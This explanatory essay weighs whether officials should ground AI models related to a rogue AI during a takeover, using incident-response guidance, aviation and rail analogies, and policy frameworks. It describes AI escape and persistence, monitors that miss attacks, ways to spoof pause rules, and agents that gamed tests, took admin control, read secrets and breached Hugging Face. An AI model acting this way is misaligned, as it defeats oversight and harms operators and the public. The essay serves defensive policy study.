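# Whether Grounding AI Systems in a Crisis Weakens the Defense Against a Rogue AI

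## What grounding means and what AI does in a cyber defense

Grounding an AI model means withdrawing it from use until someone judges it safe. The word comes from aviation, where a regulator can order every aircraft of one type to stop flying after a crash. Officials could face a similar choice if an AI model went rogue, meaning that it acted outside human control and against its operators' intentions. The choice would be harder than it is for aircraft, because the models officials want to ground may be among those that people now use to defend computer networks.

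Suppose a developer's most capable model has attempted a takeover. It has broken into outside computer systems and may have left copies of itself running on some of them, where the developer cannot reach them. The developer also sells other models built from the same starting point. Hospitals, banks and government agencies use these related models, and so do many of the security teams trying to stop the attack. As far as anyone knows, the related models have done nothing wrong. Officials have a few hours to decide whether to withdraw them.

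*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which an AI has escaped but has not yet spread to enough machines to survive losing some of them. During this phase, it still depends on computers and networks that defenders can identify. Stopping it gets much harder once this window closes, so the defenders' work counts most while officials are still deliberating.

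### Grounding and shutting down the rogue AI

Defenders can act directly against the rogue AI by shutting it down, which means killing its running processes, revoking the passwords and digital keys it uses, and disconnecting its servers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, points out that a model by itself only produces output. An ordinary program with access to accounts and tools turns that output into action, and ordinary measures can stop the program whatever the model writes. However, somebody has to control the program. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says there is "no single plug to pull" when a system runs across many machines.

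Grounding means withdrawing models that have attacked nobody. The dispute is about these models, since hardly anyone would object to shutting down the rogue AI itself. Grounding is technically easy when a model runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can just stop answering requests, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 under a US export-control order. It does nothing to the rogue AI's escaped copies. But if related models share whatever went wrong in the first one, grounding keeps them from joining the attack or sabotaging the defense while appearing to help.

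Officials also have to know which model is attacking before they can identify related models, and they may not find out in time. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stopped an intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

The idea of grounding related models is a few years old. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI developers should handle dangerous models already in use, includes a fictional case in which a developer catches a model hijacking other customers' access to gain computing power. The developer shuts the model down and refuses to replace it with any earlier model until it knows whether those have the same tendency. It also presses the rest of the industry to keep off the internet any model trained with more than 70% of the computing power used to train the faulty one. This request is much broader than the developer's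 own restrictions because it covers competitors' models on the basis of scale alone.

### Where the aviation comparison breaks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second fatal crash in under five months. The FAA based its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), on the "nearly identical design features" of the two versions of the aircraft and on the possibility that the crashes had a shared cause, though investigators had not yet found one. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, and the FAA could permit flights without passengers for testing, repair or storage. The ban lasted until November 2020, when the agency specified the fixes each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

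Much of this applies to AI. Officials would ground models because they resembled the faulty one, before knowing the cause, and would want proof that the fault was fixed before lifting the order. They would also want engineers to be able to run the grounded models in isolation, because otherwise nobody could find the fault.

The assumption that responders can do without the grounded machine doesn't carry over from aviation to AI. Rescuers and crash investigators seldom need the aircraft type that crashed, but a security team may be using a model due for withdrawal to read the attacker's traces. A rogue AI could also take advantage of the moment when its opponents lose their tools, whereas a design flaw in an aircraft does not react to the grounding.

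A railway accident that Perez recounts is a closer match. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Hand brakes and air brakes together held the train, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. The firefighters had good reason to shut down a burning engine, but that engine was also keeping the air brakes on.

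### What AI does at each stage of a response

How much a grounding would hamper the defenders depends on what they were using the models for. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standard US government guidance on handling an intrusion, covers detection, analysis, containment, eradication (removal) and recovery. These activities overlap in practice, and a team may be containing one part of an attack while still discovering another.

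**Detection** is the search for signs of an attack. Networks record far more events than people can read, so Nelson and colleagues advise organizations to use software to filter them down to a manageable number. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers first used language models in incident response for text tasks such as reading logs and interpreting alarms. When the attacker is itself an AI, detection also includes watching what AI systems do, and AI monitors have had large gaps in this work. Axios reports on one such monitor that Anthropic tested ten times on 40 simulated attacks, as described in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten attempts and caught only eight in all ten.

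**Analysis** establishes what the attacker did, how it got in and how far it has spread. Models without tools relied heavily on human analysts for this, but newer agents can search network recordings and system logs themselves. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the disk contents of ten computers that the researchers had set up and broken into, along with alerts from a security product. Each model had to reconstruct the intrusion and plan the repairs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% on average, and no model found and fixed everything on any machine. The models were good at following up alerts but much weaker at finding what no alert had flagged. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are probably out of date. Newer models may still be weaker where there are no alerts, which matters because a capable rogue AI would presumably try not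 to set any off.

**Containment** means stopping the attack from spreading, before anyone removes the attacker or restores the damaged systems. Speed matters most at this stage. In December 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance calling for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, 2026). Security companies already sell AI agents that act alone in clear cases. Blackpoint Cyber's agent, for example, contains attacks on Microsoft and Google accounts when it identifies them with high confidence (SecurityInfoWatch, *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response*, 2026).

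Still, much of containment needs no language model. Nelson and colleagues describe antivirus programs that quarantine malicious files and network equipment that moves an infected computer onto an isolated network, and a grounding order would leave those running. In the extreme case, Gruetzemacher sees containment as cutting off the data centers, networks and power on which a rogue AI depends. People would authorize those cuts and could carry them out by hand. Without their models, the defenders would mostly lose knowledge of where to cut, so they would have to switch off more.

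**Removal** clears out what the attacker left behind: malicious programs, stolen accounts, and the software flaws that let it in. This could be the hardest stage against a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its own parameters among thousands of household devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. The program reassembles the AI when it finds that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions. Wang and colleagues found that the models they tested did poorly at a simpler version of this problem. Average detection scores were 75.4% for the malicious files, processes and other objects of an intrusion, but 58.8% for "persistence mechanisms", the hidden means by which an intruder can return. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND has proposed building an AI to hunt the rogue one, though nobody has shown that this would work. Gruetzemacher thinks such a hunter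 would be more useful for removal than for containment, and warns that it would probably have to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI.

**Recovery** restores normal service from clean backups, and in the worst cases on new hardware, which often takes weeks or months. There is some evidence that defenders could manage this stage without the leading models. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a system of small models, running on the defenders' own computers, that tests repairs on a simulated copy of the network before making them. In three staged attacks on a test network of 33 components, its rate of restoring service was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than that of setups using frontier models. The gain seems to come from the planning and simulation around the models, which a team would have to build before the crisis. The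 system was also tested on only one network, and the attacker was not an AI that adapted to the defense.

Defenders read logs, trace the intruder and isolate machines in the first hours, so losing their models partway through would slow them down immediately. Finding and fixing software flaws is usually slower. A model may find a flaw in minutes, but engineers still have to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. A two-day grounding would delay most of that work by about two days. That is tolerable unless the rogue AI is getting in through an unidentified flaw, because finding the flaw is then part of containment. A grounding that lasted months, as the 737 MAX's did, would hamper both kinds of work.

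### Related models, substitutes and displacement

A related model shares a base model, a training method, training data or a developer with the rogue AI. Some models are more closely related than others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, so a fault deep in one would almost certainly have been in the other. Two models that only learned from some of the same web pages have far less in common, and a grounding order broad enough to cover them would cover most of the industry.

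Kinship between AI systems matters because systems with common origins or designs tend to fail on the same occasions, a problem called correlated failure. Suppose two AI monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same attack one time in a hundred. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both will miss it one time in ten, and the second monitor adds nothing. Related models might also share motives, so whatever led one to turn on its operators might lead the others to do the same, possibly at the same moment.

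Courts have long had to decide how much resemblance justifies a halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order and, Perez notes, faulted the department for assuming every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and some of the losses outlasted the halt.

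Displacement is the move of users from grounded models to other developers' models. For many customers, switching would take little more than a change of settings. A substitute is another model, or human labor, that does the grounded model's work. Grounding does little harm if the substitute is good, but a poor one may leave a hospital or a security team relying on a less careful developer, or on a foreign model that officials know little about, in the middle of an attack.

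Some substitutes will be open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, and which their developers cannot switch off. Defenders who run such a model on their own machines can keep using it whatever happens to its developer. But this also limits what grounding can achieve. If the rogue AI is closely related to open-weight models, officials can forbid people to use them but cannot shut them down, so the ban will mostly affect people who choose to comply.

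### The two possible errors

Perez observes that people can make two opposite mistakes even with an escalator's stop button. They can fail to press it in an emergency, as in February 2026, when riders at a station near Boston walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes, and he later died. They can also press it for no reason, which can throw riders off their feet.

Officials in the AI scenario could ground models that would have helped. The defenders would then lose time when the attacker was easiest to stop, and lifting the order the next day would not recover it. Or officials could keep using models that would betray their users. Those models would already have the defenders' passwords and plans, and they could report that a network was clean when it wasn't. Which mistake is more likely depends on how closely the related models' motives resemble the rogue model's, and probably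 nobody would know that within a few hours.

People who have to choose anyway could take one of three views. The first is that grounding deprives defenders of help when they most need it, so the related models should stay in use. The second is that the related models must be stopped first, because a defense that relies on models that might be helping the attacker may be worse than a weaker defense without them. The third is that most models should be grounded, but officials should keep running a reserve of AI systems that they vetted before the crisis and set aside for defenders.

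## The case that grounding disarms the defenders

The case against grounding can be built from four claims:

1. A rogue AI works at machine speed, so it breaks into systems faster than people can follow.
2. Human teams cannot keep up with it unless they use AI themselves.
3. The models that officials would ground are among the best tools the defenders have.
4. Defenders would obey a grounding order, and the rogue AI would not.

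If all four are true, grounding weakens the defense and leaves the attack as strong as before.

The claims about speed, human teams and the quality of the models are empirical, and may hold for one attack or generation of models but not another. The claim about obedience needs less evidence, since a copy of the rogue AI on a stolen server has no reason to stop when a regulator issues an order. But a rogue AI might be using the related models too, for example through stolen customer accounts. Grounding would then also weaken the attacker, and the outcome would depend on which side relied on those models more.

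The argument also takes for granted that the related models would serve the defenders honestly, which advocates of grounding dispute.

### Who makes the argument

Much of the argument comes from disputes in 2026 over who may use the most capable models, so it needs some adapting to fit a takeover. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, made the argument after Anthropic withdrew two models in June. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports his view that banks and the operators of other essential services should have "the best AI" for checking their own networks. He added that the US hurts its own security if its allies' infrastructure suffers because defenders there cannot get the best tools. Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives made a similar case in an open letter. Swire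 was talking about scanning for weaknesses, which organizations mostly do before an attack.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company's staff used a Chinese open-weight model to fight the intrusion. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote afterward that "defenders need wide access to near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes". He was complaining about closed programs that make defenders apply for access, in a post quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The think tank ORF Middle East adds that whoever draws up a list of approved organizations cannot anticipate whom an attacker will hit next.

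Swire wants defenders to have the best AI, whereas Wolf asks for a model that is nearly as good and immediately available. A security team that had downloaded a good open-weight model in advance would have what Wolf asks for, even during a grounding. Wolf's position, which also suits a company built around open models, is therefore as much an argument for keeping such models ready as against grounding.

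Ali Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that export controls and safety pledges cannot contain a technology that is cheap to copy, so society also needs defensive AI. Nouri describes models that learn what normal activity looks like in a system such as a power grid, flag departures from it, and contain threats before people notice them. Developers would have to harden these models against tampering because they would run deep inside critical infrastructure. However, Nouri wants them to be purpose-built and writes that "off-the-shelf chatbots won't defend the grid". A grounding order could leave purpose-built models running if they had no connection to the rogue AI.

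Developers also depend on their own models for defense. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that the company uses its models to check its code and to defend its infrastructure continuously. If an OpenAI model went rogue, an order grounding related models would take away part of the defense of the company whose engineers would probably understand the attacker best.

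### Whether people can keep up

The July intrusion gives some support to the claim about speed. Unnamed people cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) said OpenAI's models carried out the attack in hours, where a human hacker would have needed weeks. Axios also cites a report that the hacking went on for days, which would still be much faster than a person.

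There is less evidence about what human teams can do. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* states that "human-only response cannot keep pace", but OpenAI sells the AI alternative. The claim is most plausible for finding the attacker, since people can cut off a data center by hand once they know which one.

The comparison with unaided people also overstates what grounding would take away. An order that covered one developer's models would leave defenders free to use another's. They would lose whatever advantage the grounded models had over the next best ones, plus the time it takes to switch.

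### What AI has found for defenders

The best evidence that leading models are strong defensive tools comes from searches for software flaws. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, find and fix 22 security flaws. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that this model identified 271 security flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The company found no category or complexity of flaw that people could detect and the model could not.

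Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also reports that the company shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, though not all of those came from AI. A high-severity flaw is not yet a working attack, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, an isolated process with few privileges, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out of it.

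Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of internet applications, pointed the same model at more than fifty of its own code repositories. The company found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the program that gave selected organizations access to the model. The model could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack and run it to prove that it worked. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found many of the same bugs but tended to stop before combining them.

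Cloudflare's experience suggests that a substitute would have done part of the work. The security technologist Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. If Schneier is right, defenders who lost one developer's models could switch to another's with little loss.

Later results make the newest models look harder to replace. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, had identified more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI credited the model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, with helping to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. By then Mozilla had spent months fixing flaws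 that earlier models had found. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but finding so many suggests that each generation of models can find flaws that the previous one missed.

Perhaps the strongest point against grounding is that officials would first ground the models most closely related to the rogue AI, which are the most likely to find the same flaws it does. A rogue AI would probably come from the newest generation, so it could find flaws that older models overlook.

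### Prevention and help during an attack

Almost all of these results are preventive, because they make software harder to attack only once someone has repaired the flaws. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. The company had disclosed 530 such flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them.

The backlog was still large in September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes. Only about a tenth of the findings had reached the software's maintainers, because people have to check each one first.

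Companies can patch faster when the code is their own. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But companies still need people and time. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and Cloudflare warns that a team cannot patch within two hours if it takes a day to test whether a change breaks anything else. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, some of them fixed the original bug but quietly broke other code.

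Engineers already have thousands of known flaws to repair, so a grounding of a few days would do little harm if it only kept them from finding more. It would do more harm if they also used the models to check reports and write patches.

Fixing a single flaw can matter a great deal if attackers are about to use it. In 2026, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six entries against Firefox were then withdrawn (SiliconANGLE, 2026), presumably because they relied on that flaw. Defenders facing a rogue AI would first have to read its traces quickly to work out which flaw it was using.

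AI can also shorten the time computers are exposed while they wait for a patch. *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes Shirudo, a free tool for Linux computers that the two companies released in November. An AI agent reproduces an attack and writes a "shield", a small program that blocks the attack inside the operating system. The agent checks that the service still works, and a human operator approves the shield before it goes live. The machines keep running throughout, and the shield is removed when the real patch arrives. In a controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex blocked the Java4Shell attack. *KINTSUGI*, by Peng, Zhu and colleagues, proposes a similar system for web applications, where hurried code fixes often break something.

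Shields already in place should keep working during a grounding, since they are ordinary programs that run without the model, but defenders would lose the ability to write new ones. That loss might not matter for a few days if the attacker repeats itself, but it could matter within hours if the attacker switches to a new flaw whenever defenders block the old one.

There is less evidence from real attacks than on prevention. Anthropic reports that Mythos helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account. OpenAI offers its models to approved defenders for analyzing malicious software and responding to intrusions. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), an executive at the security company SpecterOps says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed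 in weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial, so it may not be typical. If it is, some research into flaws is now fast enough to help during an attack.

The loss would also depend on how much work each organization had handed over to AI. OpenAI advises companies to start with AI that only scans systems and reviews alerts, and to add limited automatic actions later, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. If officials grounded the model, a company at that early stage would lose a source of advice, but its staff could still act. A company that relied on AI for its first response and no longer had enough staff to do that work would be much worse off.

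### The same tools help attackers

The most serious objection to keeping the models available is that attackers can use them too, and Cloudflare acknowledges that the technology "cuts both ways". *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that the security company XBOW had used a publicly available model to build a working attack on the Chrome browser in six days. The attack combined three flaws, all of which Google has since fixed, and let the researchers run their own code on a Windows computer. GPT-6 Cyber helped OpenAI produce 948 programs that exploit Linux to gain greater control of a machine. Engineers could use these programs to find what to repair, but an intruder could use them as they are.

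Equal access may favor the attacker, at least at first. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to close every one on every machine. An attacker can also use a flaw immediately, without testing whether the attack breaks other software. Keeping powerful models available during a crisis might therefore help criminals more than it helps their victims.

Opponents of grounding can reply that this is mainly an argument about whether to release a model at all. Once a rogue AI has escaped, it has its own abilities and doesn't need a customer account to use them. Withdrawing related models would do more to hinder human criminals who wanted to exploit the confusion, but many of them could turn to open-weight models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI considers some of these only a few months behind the leading models in cyber capability. The reply doesn't fully answer the argument,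 because grounding would still hinder criminals who needed the best model.

Mozilla is more hopeful. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert labor looking for a single flaw that automated tools had missed. If AI makes all such flaws easy to find, the software's owners can find them first. Mozilla thinks the number of flaws is finite because people design software like Firefox so that others can understand it, but it warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, also expects the technology to favor defenders if they can patch quickly.

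That condition makes Mozilla's reply much weaker for an attack lasting days. Serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, so most of the benefit of finding them would come after the attack was over. In an attack that short, the case against grounding depends on whether defenders need the models to trace the attacker and block its next move, and on how quickly they could switch to another model.

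## The case for stopping related models first

Some people would stop related models first because they doubt those models would work honestly for the defenders. If the rogue AI's behavior came from its base model or training, related models may share its aims or have weaknesses it can exploit.

More than one model took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. An unreleased research model carried out most of it, but OpenAI found that some of the agents were running on GPT-5.6, which outside customers also use. Six days after the intrusion ended, agents running on a third OpenAI model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal service. The agents were trying to cheat on tests and don't seem to have set out to attack anyone. OpenAI found that training had rewarded behavior similar to this cheating.

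These agents ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. A related model may therefore be much safer in ordinary use than in a test. But those experiments measured how often a model cheats, which may be weak evidence of how a model would behave if it were trying to help an attacker.

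A model that defends a network also has the access an attacker wants. When agents got deep into OpenAI's systems on July 19, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A related model running that tool would already have had such credentials. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If so, grounding those models will weaken defenses more, but any that go rogue will also do more damage.

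Advocates of stopping first also argue that officials can lift a grounding order if it proves unnecessary, but can't recall copies of an AI that has spread to unknown computers. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, for example, the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access once it had new tests and closer monitoring.

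Lifting an order does not restore the time that defenders lost, so the argument must also assume that people can usually survive a few days of weaker defense but may not survive an AI that has escaped for good. This is plausible when people can still contain the attack by hand, but much less so if the attacker escapes because the defenders have lost their models.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes much further than grounding. It calls for an "Off Switch", the means to find and shut down dangerous AI anywhere in the world, partly because defensive technology may not always be enough to prevent harm. One emergency it describes is an AI that copies itself out of its developer's control and tries to gain power. The proposed halt would last for years and could cover both training new models and using existing ones.

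### Containment before removal

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, describes in more detail what to stop and when. It covers incidents in which regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly but still possible, and divides the response into two steps. The first is containment, whose targets include robots and factories as well as data centers, networks and power. The AI may survive this step, provided it can no longer act freely. The second step, "threat neutralization", removes it. People should finish this step before lifting the restrictions, because otherwise any surviving copies can start again and the danger returns to roughly where it was.

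Gruetzemacher also distinguishes two kinds of incident. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately works against human control and adapts to whatever people do. Officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. In an accidental incident, no AI intends a takeover, but many systems interact too quickly for people to follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. This calls for circuit breakers, automatic stops that people set up in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them.

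The measures for each kind fall into three classes of severity:

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points at which a person must approve |
| 1: significant limits | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
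| 2: widespread shutdown | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links between their infrastructure |

Countermeasure AI, which defenders use against the rogue AI, appears only in the mildest class. Gruetzemacher gives it a small part in containment because it can't immediately cut an attacker off from computers and power. The ranking isn't strict, since AI tools for fighting a rogue AI would fall in Class 1 according to a footnote, and they have a larger role in the framework once containment has succeeded.

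A Class 1 response would take many of the defenders' models offline whether or not officials grounded them. Most leading models run in data centers, and customers reach them over the internet. If authorities shut down the data centers in one region or cut the networks around them, security teams lose the models that run there. A defense built on these models could fail just as the attack became serious. This weakens the complaint that grounding disarms defenders, except for teams that run models on their own computers.

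Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of measures once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly the damage the measures would cause. Grounding a group of models would usually do far less damage than shutting down a national network, so by this rule it should come much earlier. But the damage from grounding includes whatever the attacker achieves because the defense is weaker, and nobody can estimate this accurately during the first hours.

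The framework is also hard to apply before anyone knows what kind of incident is under way. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, and acknowledges that officials would need a way to tell adversarial incidents from accidental ones. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the agents deliberately got around human controls but did so only to score well on a test. The difference matters because after an accident, related models could return quickly in what Gruetzemacher calls a "safe mode", with limited functions while engineers check them. After an attempted takeover, the restrictions would stay until someone had verified that the threat was gone, which could take months.

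### OpenAI's decisions before the intrusion

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is the best real-world evidence of the harm that waiting can do. The company was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be separate from the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity there. Responders traced it to one of the tests, in which agents were misusing an internal software service, partly to exchange messages with one another. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

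The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on July 4. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, canceled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Agents reached the public internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

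OpenAI had repaired the service but restarted the same models. Some of the agents that ran after the restart had been in training while earlier agents were exchanging messages, and they found a new way to exchange them. The repairs could not remove what the models had learned. If OpenAI had kept the models stopped until it understood why they were behaving this way, it might have prevented the intrusion.

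OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. One of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access around May 26, but the leaders of incident response still did not understand their significance in early July. The June decision probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does now. Agents in a hacking test have to probe computers, so some of their activity will look like an attack, and a company that stopped for every alert would finish few tests.

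OpenAI again lost several hours to delay on July 19. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. The agents had begun reading the 956 secrets by 14:43. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours earlier.

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay on the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive in 2023, explains why people put off such decisions. Shutting down an AI immediately hurts identifiable people, such as customers and shareholders, while the benefit is a smaller chance of disaster for everyone. If the shutdown works, nothing happens, and critics can say it was unnecessary. Each short delay also seems reasonable by itself. The essay's examples include Hurricane Katrina, when the mayor of New Orleans resisted ordering a mandatory evacuation until the day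 before the storm and more than 70,000 people were unable to leave.

### The 30-minute rule

After the intrusion, OpenAI changed what its staff must do when they are unsure whether an alert is false. AI monitors now examine models' actions and written reasoning during training and testing, and the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

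Staff now need a reason to continue a test rather than a reason to stop it, as they did in June, so under the new rule they pause when they are uncertain. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also wants to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, and Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully autonomous.

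As a precaution, OpenAI stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. The company writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored.

However, these pauses only set back research. Stopping a hacking test takes no tool away from a hospital or a security team, so OpenAI could pause without weakening anyone's defense. Its record is good evidence for stopping a misbehaving model and keeping it stopped until someone understands why it misbehaved, but much weaker evidence on whether to withdraw a well-behaved model that defenders are using during an attack.

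A rogue AI could also exploit a similar rule for defenders' models. If it knew the rule, it could plant evidence that a related model was misbehaving, and people would have half an hour to prove the evidence false. If they failed, the rogue AI would have switched off part of the defense without breaking into it. Officials could make this harder by keeping the exact triggers secret or requiring evidence from separate monitors, but either precaution would make the rule more complicated.

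OpenAI eventually grounded the models most closely related to the main attacker. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the models' parameters. On July 25 it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. But it kept its products available and used other models of its own to search its infrastructure for weaknesses, including some that officials might have grounded under a broader order.

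### Whether grounding reaches the attacker

The main objection to stopping related models first is that the attacker may keep running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people can often switch off an AI on known computers. But a shutdown may fail if the harmful activity has spread to other systems, or if people and programs have already acted on the AI's output.

How far a shutdown reaches depends on where the copies are. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI, and their paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* assesses the technology this would require. They see no technical obstacle to controlling AI at the level of data centers, and they think an AI confined to data centers would be fairly straightforward to shut down. But they judge that there are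 not even working prototypes of tools for monitoring or restricting AI on ordinary consumers' computers, and that finding copies that have spread there could be "effectively impossible".

Even a developer may struggle to find every copy of its own models. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* imagines an engineer trying to switch off GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The model ran in dozens of places, including services Microsoft operated separately, and probably in experiments that nobody had listed. A similar but smaller case occurred in July 2026. Six days after the reported shutdown of the research model's family, OpenAI found another version and shut that down too. Nothing suggests that this version did any harm in the meantime, but OpenAI had missed it at first even though the company was searching its own computers for its own model, and the model wasn't hiding.

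### Evidence from crisis games

Since nobody has had to stop an AI takeover, researchers have used games to explore how people might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the president on national security, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor.

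The game had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had attacked, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

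Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure. They preferred targeted shutdowns to stopping everything, but thought the government was poorly prepared to carry them out. The government would need to know which machines were in use and which were most at risk, and to work with the companies that made and ran them. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines.

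The players also wanted experts who could quickly analyze the rogue AI, work out where it came from and develop countermeasures. Many noted that most people with these skills worked at private AI companies. In every run, at least some players thought that defending against AI attacks would probably require AI, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly. A broad grounding order could conflict with these wishes. Engineers could still study a captured copy of the attacker on isolated computers, but they might lose the models they would use to analyze it.

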